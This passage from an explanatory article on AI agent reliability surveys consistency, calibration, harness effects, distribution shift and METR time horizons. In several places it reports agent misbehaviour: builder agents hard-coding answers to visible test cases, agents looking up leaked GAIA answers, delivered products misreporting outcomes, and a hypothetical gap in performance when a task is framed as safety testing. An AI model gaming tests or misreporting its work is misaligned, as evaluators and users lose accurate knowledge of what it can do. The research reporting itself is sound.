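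Predictability also has three scores, all based on the agent's confidence ratings. Calibration measures whether the ratings match the agent's success rate on average. The researchers group tasks by stated confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the success rate in each group, average the gaps weighted by group size, and subtract the result from 1. In one of the paper's invented examples, a team lets a code-reviewing agent block any change when its confidence exceeds 85%. The team later finds that the agent's 90% ratings were right only 55% of the time and that it has blocked dozens of good changes.

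Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so ratings that carry no information score about 0.5. An agent can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. For example, an agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone find the failures.

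The Brier score combines the two:

Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

where confidence runs from 0 to 1 and the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

The last two scores concern safety, by which the researchers mean how often an agent breaks a rule and how bad the result is. On τ-bench, the rules forbid charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping identity checks, exposing other customers' data, making changes that the customer didn't request, and giving in to pressure to bend policy. Compliance is the share of runs without a violation. For runs with one, GPT-4o rates the severity, which counts as 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The combined score is

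safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. The researchers leave out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

### What changed in newer models

The table compares two pairs of models, using the tracker's results as of November 25, 2026. The Gemini figures come from Princeton University's *Provider* page on Google, and the GPT figures come from its *Benchmark* page on GAIA and its pages on single models, such as *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The failure rates for reworded tasks follow from the robustness ratio.

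| Benchmark and model | Failure rate | Failure rate, reworded | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | 68% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21% | 30% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| GAIA, GPT-5.2 | 67% | 76% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| GAIA, GPT-5.5 | 37% | 43% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
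| τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41% | 51% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| τ-bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19% | 26% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| τ-bench, GPT-5.2 | 40% | 47% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| τ-bench, GPT-5.5 | 21% | 21% or less | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

The tracker has no models from after May 2026, so the table doesn't describe the strongest agents now in use. Small differences on τ-bench also mean little. With only 26 tasks, GPT-5.5's failure rate on similar new tasks could plausibly be from about 7% to 34%.

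Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved only a little while accuracy has improved a lot. Averaged over both benchmarks, the oldest model, Claude 3 Haiku, fails 83% of the time and has an overall reliability score of 0.69. The newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fails 20% of the time and scores 0.85. The reliability gain looks small partly because even the worst agent scores 0.69. Gemini 3.5 Flash closed about half of the gap between Claude 3 Haiku's reliability score and a perfect one, compared with about three quarters of the gap for accuracy. Measured this way, reliability still lags, but by less than it looks from the raw figures.

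Calibration improved in every pair in the table, but discrimination improved clearly only for GPT on τ-bench, and that result comes from 16 failed runs on seven or eight tasks. For Gemini Flash on GAIA, discrimination dropped from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model's ratings are closer to its true success rate on average but less useful for identifying which answers are wrong.

Rewording the questions still raises Gemini 3.5 Flash's failure rate on GAIA from 21% to 30%. The researchers suggest that rewording does less damage on τ-bench because an agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas on GAIA a slight misreading can lead it to a different web search. Some of the effect may also come from rewordings that change how hard a question is. The paper gives a sample question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one of GPT-4o's versions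 asks for the population of Paris, which is easier. Other versions could be harder if they lose a detail. The paper describes an automatic filter for very short rewordings but no check that each one kept the original meaning.

Most agents seem to tolerate failing tools well. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 kept at least 95% of their normal success rate. The exception was GPT-5.2, whose failure rate rose from 67% to 79%. The test was mild, however. The researchers set the chance of a fault at 20% per call, but in the paper's pseudocode, the program that injects the fault then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent therefore sees a fault in only

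0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

of its calls. An agent that makes 20 calls would get through about two thirds of its tasks without meeting a single fault. High scores on this test are weak evidence about an hour-long outage or a tool that fails every time. The changed formats were mild too, and the researchers note that they did not try changes such as a new version of a tool or a reorganised database. Results across different harnesses, which the next section covers, are a more demanding test.

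Rule violations became much rarer. On τ-bench, GPT-4o found violations in 50 of Claude 3 Haiku's 78 runs and in five of GPT-5.5's. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. The average severity of GPT-5.5's violations was 0.6, so at least one must have been high severity. On GAIA every agent complied in at least 98% of runs, probably because a question-answering agent can do little damage. Nobody has yet checked GPT-4o's verdicts against human judgement, and the paper lists this as future work.

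An agent that does well on one benchmark may do less well on the other. On Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model has a consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. It ranks second of 15 for overall reliability on τ-bench but eighth on GAIA. A company that knew only one of these results could badly misjudge how consistent the agent would be on the company's own work.

### Errors in the two benchmarks

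Princeton University's *Benchmark* page lists several kinds of fault in the 24 airline tasks that the researchers dropped: answer keys with the wrong passenger details, answer keys that require the agent to break its own policy (for instance, by cancelling a flight that the policy protects), vague instructions, and requests for dates that have already passed.

Gemini 2.5 Pro fails 47% of the original 50 tasks and 28% of the 26 verified ones. The two figures come from different runs, and the verified tasks may be easier, so bad grading may not explain the whole gap. Bad grading also affects other measures, such as calibration. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration is 0.56 on the original tasks and 0.77 on the verified ones.

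GAIA had the opposite problem, because agents could find the answers. The researchers found that the correct answer was in a file the agent could access, that file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and that some agents went straight to websites that host GAIA's answers. They closed all three routes before producing the final results. They also added missing software, without which agents had failed every task with an Excel file. The leaks could only lower the measured failure rate and the missing software could only raise it, so the earlier rate may have been too high or too low.

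### Where the scores still depend on accuracy

Several of the measures that Rabanser and colleagues present as independent of accuracy in fact depend on it. An agent that fails every task has an outcome consistency of 1. The results include less extreme cases. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that model a consistency of 0.76, not far below GPT-5.5's 0.83. But Claude 3 Haiku got the same result three times on 19 tasks, and it failed at least 16 of those. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash both have a consistency of 0.84, although Claude 3 Haiku fails 87% of the questions and Gemini fails 21%.

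This weakens the paper's finding that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. That may be true, but small models also have more tasks that they fail every time, which raises their consistency without making them more useful. Reporting pass^k beside outcome consistency would distinguish consistent success from consistent failure, because tasks that an agent always fails add nothing to pass^k.

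The Brier score also depends on accuracy. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task has a Brier score of 0.33 if it succeeds 17% of the time and 0.83 if it succeeds 80% of the time, although its ratings are equally uninformative in both cases. The Brier score accounts for about four fifths of the 0.16 difference in overall reliability between Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Consistency rose only from 0.72 to 0.77, and robustness from 0.92 to 0.97. The part of reliability that doesn't simply follow from higher accuracy has therefore improved even less than the overall score suggests.

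The overall score is also a single average, so it has the same drawback as a single error rate. On GAIA, one agent that fails 74% of the questions scores 0.82 and ranks fifth, three places above GPT-5.5, which fails 37% and scores 0.79. The ranking makes sense only to someone who already knows the accuracy figures and wants to know what they leave out. The researchers advise users to look at the individual measures that matter for their application.

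Scoring safety separately prevents a good consistency score from offsetting a dangerous violation, but the safety score still averages together violations of different severity. One high-severity violation in 100 runs gives a score of 0.99, and so do four low-severity ones. Aviation, by contrast, sets a separate target for catastrophic failures of fewer than one in a billion flight hours. A buyer of an agent that can issue refunds or delete records would do better to ask for the number of violations at each level of severity.

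### The authors' replies to objections

In the paper's appendix, Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measurement even as agents become more capable. Two imperfect agents can have equal accuracy while one fails on a fixed set of tasks and the other fails unpredictably. Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway, but only for an agent that never fails, since it would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report full confidence every time. They note that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep making harder benchmarks as agents improve.

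The objection becomes stronger before accuracy reaches 100%, as the range of possible pass^5 values shows. The upper figure is for an agent like C and the lower for one like D.

| Success rate | Possible pass^5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.33 to 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 95% | 0.77 to 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 99% | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.04 |

An accuracy of 99% leaves little uncertainty about the chance that an agent succeeds on all five attempts, but for 100 attempts the same calculation gives a range from 0.37 to 0.99. Measuring consistency separately is therefore still useful when a very accurate agent handles the same kind of request hundreds of times, or when a single failure has serious consequences. Accuracy on a benchmark's own wording also doesn't show how much worse an agent does when users phrase things differently.

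Another objection is that some kinds of reliability are undesirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is consistent but not very useful. The authors reply that users can reweight or drop any measure that conflicts with their goals. This is sensible, but the overall score then has no fixed meaning until somebody states the weights.

They also explain why they don't use the classical definition of reliability, the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. That definition requires a clear idea of failure, an operational profile and a stated set of operating conditions. They think agents currently lack all three, because people can ask them nearly anything and the websites and tools they use keep changing. They describe their scores as a first measurable step towards such a definition, not a substitute for it. Their argument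 is strongest for general-purpose assistants. An airline whose agent only changes and cancels bookings can define failure and count its requests by type, so it has less reason to rely only on the general scores.

The Princeton researchers argue that the more an agent does without human review, the more reliable it needs to be. A programmer can reject a coding assistant's suggested change, which helps explain why such tools spread despite frequent mistakes. But when a customer-service agent issues a refund, no one checks it before it takes effect. If both fail 10% of the time and the programmer catches nine mistakes in ten, 1% of the coding assistant's work goes wrong unnoticed, compared with 10% of the customer-service agent's.

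Many companies will want something in between, where the agent acts alone when it is confident and passes other cases to a person. Calibration helps them choose the cut-off, but the plan works only if discrimination is good. Gemini 3.5 Flash has a discrimination of 0.52 on τ-bench, so an airline whose staff checked the half of cases where the agent was least confident would catch only slightly more failures than if they checked a random half.

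## What happens when an agent leaves its test conditions

The typos and brief tool faults in the Princeton tests were mild changes. In use, an agent may also face tasks unlike any in its tests, run in a different harness, or receive a familiar task with different instructions. Experiments from 2026 give some idea of how much each of these can change the failure rate.

### Agents built from two examples

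Developers often build an agent by trying it on a few example tasks and fixing whatever goes wrong. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave this job to coding agents, which they call builders. In ten of the benchmark's 25 tasks, the builder started with a written requirement and an empty folder and had to build a complete agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs, analyses databases or fixes bugs.

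The builder could test its work on two visible cases and got scores and feedback each time. The researchers then froze the new agent and ran it on six hidden cases, which covered other parts of the same written requirement. For the PDF translator, one visible case was a partly scanned, four-page English document to be translated into Chinese. One hidden case was a two-column paper to be translated into Japanese, with a paragraph split across two pages. A model graded each result from 0 to 100 against a list of requirements, so these scores are not pass rates.

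Five builders attempted each of the ten tasks once, producing 50 agents. On the hidden cases, the agents averaged 11.2, and 20 of them scored zero. The eleven agents that had scored at least 90 on the visible cases averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones.

Wang and colleagues kept detailed records of 270 runs on hidden cases. Of these, 157 (58%) got an automatic zero, nearly always because the agent stopped with an error or ran out of time. The published scores imply that the other 113 runs averaged about 27 points, so the overall average would have been only about 27 even if the failed runs had gone as well as the rest.

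The paper doesn't divide the eleven agents' losses between failing to run and fitting the visible examples, which would be hard because fitting the examples can cause an agent to fail to run. One of the eleven, a database-analysis agent built by Qwen3.6, was a single script that never called a language model. It looked for phrases from the two visible requests and ran queries written for them. It scored 96 on the visible cases. On five of the six hidden cases it stopped after a hundredth of a second because no phrase matched, and on the sixth it looked for a table that didn't exist. All six count as execution failures, although they were caused by fitting to the examples.

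In another five tasks, the builders improved an agent that already worked. The visible and hidden cases came from the same pool, but the builders gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and only 1.8 on the hidden ones. In 14 of the 25 attempts, they had written rules for particular visible tasks. The procedure also kept whichever version scored highest on the visible cases, which favours versions that scored well by luck. A test score therefore becomes too optimistic once somebody has used it to choose between versions, even if the mix of tasks stays the same.

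Most of these results come from one attempt per builder and task, and scores vary a lot between attempts. When GPT-5.6 Sol added the same feature to a tutoring product three times, it scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5.

### The same model in another harness

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks based on more than ten million real requests to AI assistants. One task was to choose a restaurant when a saved web page and a recent email disagreed about whether it was open. Each model attempted each task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. One model did not run in one harness, which left 53,100 runs.

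The table shows the failure rates of the five best models in their best and worst harnesses.

| Model | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.7% (Pi) | 44.6% (Claude Code) | 9.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34.7% (Hermes) | 40.0% (OpenClaw, Codex) | 5.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35.3% (Hermes) | 46.8% (Claude Code) | 11.5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 36.3% (Codex) | 45.9% (Claude Code) | 9.6 |
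| Muse Wonder Full | 44.0% (Pi) | 61.9% (Claude Code) | 17.9 |

The harness can change which of two models does better. GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi but loses to it by 7.6 points in Claude Code. Averaging over models can hide such differences, because a model that does badly in one harness can offset another that does well there. Averaged over the 11 models that ran in every harness, the harnesses' failure rates are all between 54.8% and 57.1%, which makes the harness seem hardly to matter.

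Some of the differences between harnesses come from runs that delivered no files. In Claude Code, 18.9% of Muse Wonder Full's runs left no files, while in Pi none did. Without those runs, its failure rate in Claude Code drops from 61.9% to 53.0%, which closes about half the gap with Pi. Gemini 4 Carbon left no files in about 13% of its runs in both Pi and Claude Code. Without such runs, its failure rate is between 35% and 40% in all five harnesses. The model seems to do the everyday work about equally well in each, but in Pi and Claude Code it often fails to deliver any files.

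The comparison also depends on what counts as a failure. In the restaurant task, agents picked the right place in 522 of 531 attempts, but 331 attempts failed only because the agents didn't name the files behind the choice. When Koc and colleagues dropped the requirements to name sources and handle outdated information, GPT-6 Astra's average failure rate fell from 37.5% to 25.3%, and the harness Codex moved from fourth place to first. The change in rank matters less than it sounds, because the top four harnesses had been within 0.2 points of each other.

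Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, found much larger effects on more demanding work. They ran four models in four harnesses, with four attempts per task. These are the failure rates of one of the models, MiniMax M3:

| Benchmark | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-45 (difficult bug fixes) | 69% | 37% | 48% | 69% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 78% | 60% | 67% | 65% |
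| VitaBench (customer services) | 49% | 51% | 51% | 55% |
| LOCA-Bench (long histories) | 76% | 79% | 87% | 13% |

On LOCA-Bench, changing the harness cuts the same model's failure rate from 87% to 13%. Codex, the best harness there, is the worst for the same model on the bug fixes and the customer-service tasks. LOCA-Bench tasks have very long histories, so the way a harness shortens or stores the history may matter a great deal. The study compared whole harnesses, so it can't confirm that explanation.

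Published figures also differ because they count repeated attempts differently. In OpenCode, MiniMax M3 solved 62.8% of the bug fixes on an average attempt, but 82.2% in at least one of four attempts (pass@4). Given these two figures, the share it solved in all four attempts (pass^4) could be anywhere from 4% to 56%.

The tools around a model can change while the harness stays the same. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, where the agent chose from a library of skills, which are packaged instructions for particular jobs. They counted a run as a valid completion if it ended normally and left something to grade, whether right or wrong. Enlarging the library from 200 skills to 900 lowered the quality of the work more than the rate of valid completion, so an operator who watched only for crashes would have underestimated the damage.

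A model can complete more of its runs validly and still score lower. On ClawMark, a test of office work spread over several days, Kimi K2.7 completed 100% of its runs validly in Codex but scored 12 out of 100. In DeepAgents, it completed 53% validly and scored 59.

### Equal scores that hide different failures

Agents often control a computer through Bash, a program that interprets typed commands and gives special meanings to characters such as quotation marks and dollar signs. If a harness forwards a command to another machine, Bash may interpret those characters a second time, so a correct command can write the wrong text or change the wrong file.

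Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QuoteBench*, measured this with 56 small tasks, such as creating a file that contains an exact line full of quotes and symbols. They had each model write its commands, and then ran the same commands both directly and through an extra layer of interpretation. They also told the model about the extra layer, had it write new commands, and ran those both ways. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rates were:

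| | Run directly | Run through the extra layer |
|---|---|---|
| Commands written for direct use | 5.4% | 69.6% |
| Commands written for the extra layer | 44.6% | 8.9% |

The extra layer raises the failure rate by 64 points if the model's instructions stay the same. Matching instructions remove 61 of those points, because the model then writes its commands differently. An evaluator who tested each set-up only with matching instructions would see failure rates of 5.4% and 8.9%, and would conclude that the layer does little harm. But a company that starts forwarding commands to a remote machine without changing the model's instructions gets a failure rate of 69.6%.

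Across eight model configurations, the extra layer alone raised the failure rate by 55 to 73 percentage points. Telling the model about the layer lowered the rate by 30 to 61 points in six configurations but didn't help in the other two. Li and colleagues chose text that Bash is likely to misread, so these rates don't apply to ordinary commands. Whoever adds the layer can also easily prevent the problem, if they know about it, by using software that marks the special characters correctly or saves the command as a script first.

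Some of the failures were also hard to detect. A command returns a code when it ends, and zero means success, but between 23% and 47% of the failed commands returned zero. A check that relies on this code catches only 53–77% of failures, so a true failure rate of 10% would appear as 5.3–7.7%. Reports from agents can mislead in the same way. When the builders studied by Wang and colleagues added features to existing agents, 13 of the 33 products they delivered reported at least one outcome that contradicted the product's own records.

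### The same task with different instructions

An agent's results can also change when the task and the software stay the same but the instructions differ. Wang and colleagues tested this on two of their tasks, the PDF translator and an agent that turns documents into slides. They compared three attempts using the builder's usual instructions with three that also included a suggested design. With the suggestion, the translators' average rose from 39.2 points to 40.4, while the slide-making agents dropped from 29.6 to 7.4. With so few attempts, the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

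The stated purpose of a task could matter too. Suppose an agent fails 10% of coding tasks when they are described as product development, and 20% of the same tasks when they are described as safety testing. A benchmark with equal numbers of each would give a failure rate of 15%, which is wrong for both. A company can check for such a gap by giving the agent the same tasks with each description.

### What reweighting can correct

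A company can correct for a new mix of tasks by putting its own shares into the weighted sum. To see the limits of this, let *p* be a task type's share of the test and *q* its share of real use, and let *f* be its failure rate in the test and *g* its failure rate in use. If the test covered every type, then

failure rate in use − failure rate in the test = sum of (*q* − *p*) × *f* + sum of *q* × (*g* − *f*)

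Reweighting gives the first sum, which requires only the test results and the new shares. The second sum requires *g*, which someone has to measure under the new conditions.

Reweighting should work well for the results in *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan et al., 2026), which tested seven models on 136 tasks about getting software to run on servers. The agent had to repair a broken configuration in 70 of the tasks and write a new one in the other 66. Every model did better on repairs, by 30.7 points on average. The models failed about 33% of all attempts, which implies failure rates of about 18% on repairs and 49% on new configurations. A team whose work is 90% repairs should expect these models to fail about 21% of the time, and a team whose work is 90% new configurations should expect about 46%.

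Reweighting doesn't help when the error rate within a task type changes. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* tests models on software problems from both public and private code. GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the problems in public code and 14.9% of those in private commercial code, and Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 17.8%. These are 2025 models, so the scores are out of date, but the drops illustrate the problem. If a company treats "fix a problem in our code" as one task type, that type makes up 100% of the tasks both in testing and in use, so there is nothing to reweight. The company could split the type into public and private code, but only because Scale AI had already measured both.

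For a task type that nobody tested, all that is certain is that the failure rate is somewhere between 0% and 100%. If such tasks make up a share *u* of the work, and the agent fails at rate *R* on everything else, its overall failure rate is between

(1 − *u*) × *R* and (1 − *u*) × *R* + *u*

Agent A from the first section, which fails 2% of routine tasks and 30% of unusual ones, shows how these changes add up:

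| Situation | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Original mix, 95% routine | 3.4% |
| Routine share falls to 80% | 7.6% |
| A new harness also raises the routine failure rate to 10% | 14% |
| A tenth of all requests are also of an untested type | 12.6% to 22.6% |

A company that only reweighted would expect 7.6% throughout. It could catch the change in the third row by running 100 routine requests in the new harness and checking the results. Six or more failures would occur less than 2% of the time if the failure rate were still 2%, but about 94% of the time if it had risen to 10%. A smaller rise, such as from 2% to 3%, would take thousands of requests to detect reliably.

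### The case for a broader benchmark

A broader benchmark would help, up to a point. If it already included the new tasks, harnesses and framings, users would need only their own weights. A team can reweight the results of Ding and colleagues only because their study covered both repairs and new configurations. Breadth also helps with ranking, as Hardy and colleagues found when they spread the same number of tasks over more benchmarks.

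Each new kind of condition multiplies the number of runs needed. Koc and colleagues needed 53,100 runs for 100 tasks. Repeating that design for every combination of four sets of tools and two framings would take about 425,000. Testers can't safely skip most of the combinations and estimate them from averages, because an average can badly mispredict a particular pairing of model and harness, as MiniMax M3's results in Codex show. The results would also apply only to the versions tested, and both models and harnesses change often.

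Broad public benchmarks also tend to end up in training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company stopped reporting scores on that set of software problems because the scores increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training. A model can then rarely fail on the benchmark's tasks but often fail on a customer's tasks of the same type. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping their test cases private, but they still have just as many conditions to test.

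A broad test can still help a buyer whose own conditions it doesn't cover, because it shows roughly how sensitive each model is to changes in conditions. Claude Fable 5.2's failure rate varied by about five percentage points across five harnesses, and Muse Wonder Full's by about 18. A buyer with a sixth harness therefore has some reason to expect Claude Fable 5.2's failure rate to change less, although five popular harnesses are not a random sample. A company that has settled on one harness, a fixed set of tools and a handful of request types would learn more from testing a few hundred of its own requests than from a benchmark ten times as broad.

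## How errors accumulate over long tasks

An agent usually fails more often on longer tasks, even when the harness, the instructions and the kind of work stay the same. The simplest explanation is that a longer task has more steps at which something can go wrong. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the result of one step doesn't affect the next, and a single wrong step ruins the whole task. Its chance of completing *N* steps is then

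success rate = *p*ᴺ

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes about 90% of ten-step tasks, 61% of 50-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. Its success rate falls below half at 69 steps. The same agent can therefore fail 10% of tasks on one benchmark and 63% on another only because the second has longer tasks.

### Small gains per step

How long can a task be before the success rate drops too low? Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, answer this by turning the calculation round. Let *s* be the success rate that the user needs and *H* the number of steps, which they call the horizon length. Setting *p*ᴴ equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives *H* × ln *p* = ln *s*, so

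*H* = ln *s* ÷ ln *p*

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

When errors are rare, an agent's horizon at 50% success, meaning the length of task it can complete half the time, is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% on a benchmark of single steps is enough to do this, though many readers would take the half-point gain for noise.

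Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that progress can look slower than it is. A model has to raise its step accuracy from 50% to 71% to extend its horizon from one step to two, but only from 98.9% to 99.5% to extend it from 64 steps to 128. The length of the tasks a model can complete can therefore keep doubling while its scores on short tests barely rise.

They tested this by giving a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99, and then naming words one after another while the model kept a running total. The model only had to look up each number and add it, with no planning or outside knowledge. When models could reason first and handle many words in one reply, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps, against 432 for the next best, Claude Sonnet 4. If these are horizons at 50% success and each model's accuracy is constant, they correspond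 to step accuracies of 99.97% and 99.84%. Detecting that difference reliably would take thousands of single-step trials, but the difference makes one model's horizon nearly five times the other's.

### METR's time horizon

Steps are easy to count when the task is keeping a running total, but harder to count in real work, where one agent edits a file with a single command and another uses five. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

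METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *T*)ᵇ)

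Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *T* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates a separate *T* and *b* for each agent, then reads the 80% horizon off the resulting curve.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, who take longer than someone who already knows the code. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. METR wants tasks whose parts depend on one another, such as debugging a system where each fix reveals a new problem.

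### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for the same data. The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step or moment, given no failure so far. If an agent has a constant hazard rate for each minute of human time, its success rate falls by half every time the task gets longer by a fixed amount:

success rate = 0.5^(*t* ÷ *T*)

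The 50% horizon *T* then works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, because doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

This is the *p*ᴺ model without the need to decide what a step is. It gives the same answer for one 60-minute task as for six 10-minute tasks that must all succeed. The horizon at any other success rate *s* also follows from the half-life:

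horizon at *s* = *T* × ln *s* ÷ ln 0.5

Compared with the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long, the 90% horizon about a seventh as long, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth as long. Each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99% and so on) divides the horizon by ten.

Ord drew this curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. He called for a formal statistical comparison but did not run one. He claimed only that the data gave no good reason to assume the hazard systematically rises or falls, not that it is exactly constant.

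METR's measurements allow a partial check of the prediction that a model's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures of two hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. Both ratios are below the prediction, and GPT-5's is further from it.

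Some of that gap may come from measurement error. In March, METR (2026) examined its own assumptions and concluded that errors in the human times probably lower the 80% horizons and, for the most capable models, raise the 50% horizons. Either effect would make the ratio too low.

### Extrapolating from 27 hours

The longest horizons are now far beyond GPT-5's. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November update, puts the best public models at up to 27 hours with 50% success and estimates that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Few companies would delegate 27 hours of work with a 50% chance of failure, so the horizons at higher success rates matter more to them. The table extrapolates from the 27-hour horizon in two ways, once with a constant hazard and once with METR's curve at the steepness implied by GPT-5's two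 horizons.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | GPT-5's steepness |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |

Only the 27-hour figure was measured. The two curves differ by less than a factor of two at 80% but by about a factor of four at 99%, so the choice of curve matters most for companies that need the highest reliability.

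If the hazard is constant and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon will reach 27 hours about six months after the 50% horizon did, and the 99% horizon about 22 months after. Ord estimated about one year and four years because horizons were then doubling every seven months. METR also expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since its 50% and 80% trends are similar. But between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, the 50% horizon grew 2.3-fold and the 80% horizon only 1.7-fold. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to rely on a fixed ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons.

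METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. If a set-up mistake makes one task in a hundred impossible, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Under a constant hazard, an agent that succeeds on 95% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 46% of 30-minute ones. The extrapolated 99% horizon of 23 minutes falls within this range. If two-minute and 23-minute tasks are about equally hard, a tiny change in an agent's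 success rate could move its 99% horizon from one to the other.

The 50% horizons are uncertain too. METR had few long tasks: even after it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set, and the November tests used new, harder tasks.

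Better tasks don't remove the uncertainty in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people differ, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. But the doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

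A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are neater than most work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with horizons projected from METR's results and models' general capability scores. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Errors in the projection could explain part of this gap, as could differences between the companies' tasks and METR's. Some of the internal requests may also have been impossible, as Naam discusses. Still, the gap is far larger than the difference between the two curves in the table, so a company with messy work should worry more about distribution shift than about whether the hazard is constant.

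### Easy and hard tasks on one curve

METR describes what a 50% success rate meant for GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts at a task would have all had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. So tasks of similar length differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent.

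These differences can make the hazard seem to fall when it doesn't. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant 1% chance of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a constant 10% chance. The table shows what an analyst would see after pooling all the tasks.

| Steps completed | Easy tasks still going | Hard tasks still going | Pooled success so far | Pooled hazard at the next step |
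|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.5% |
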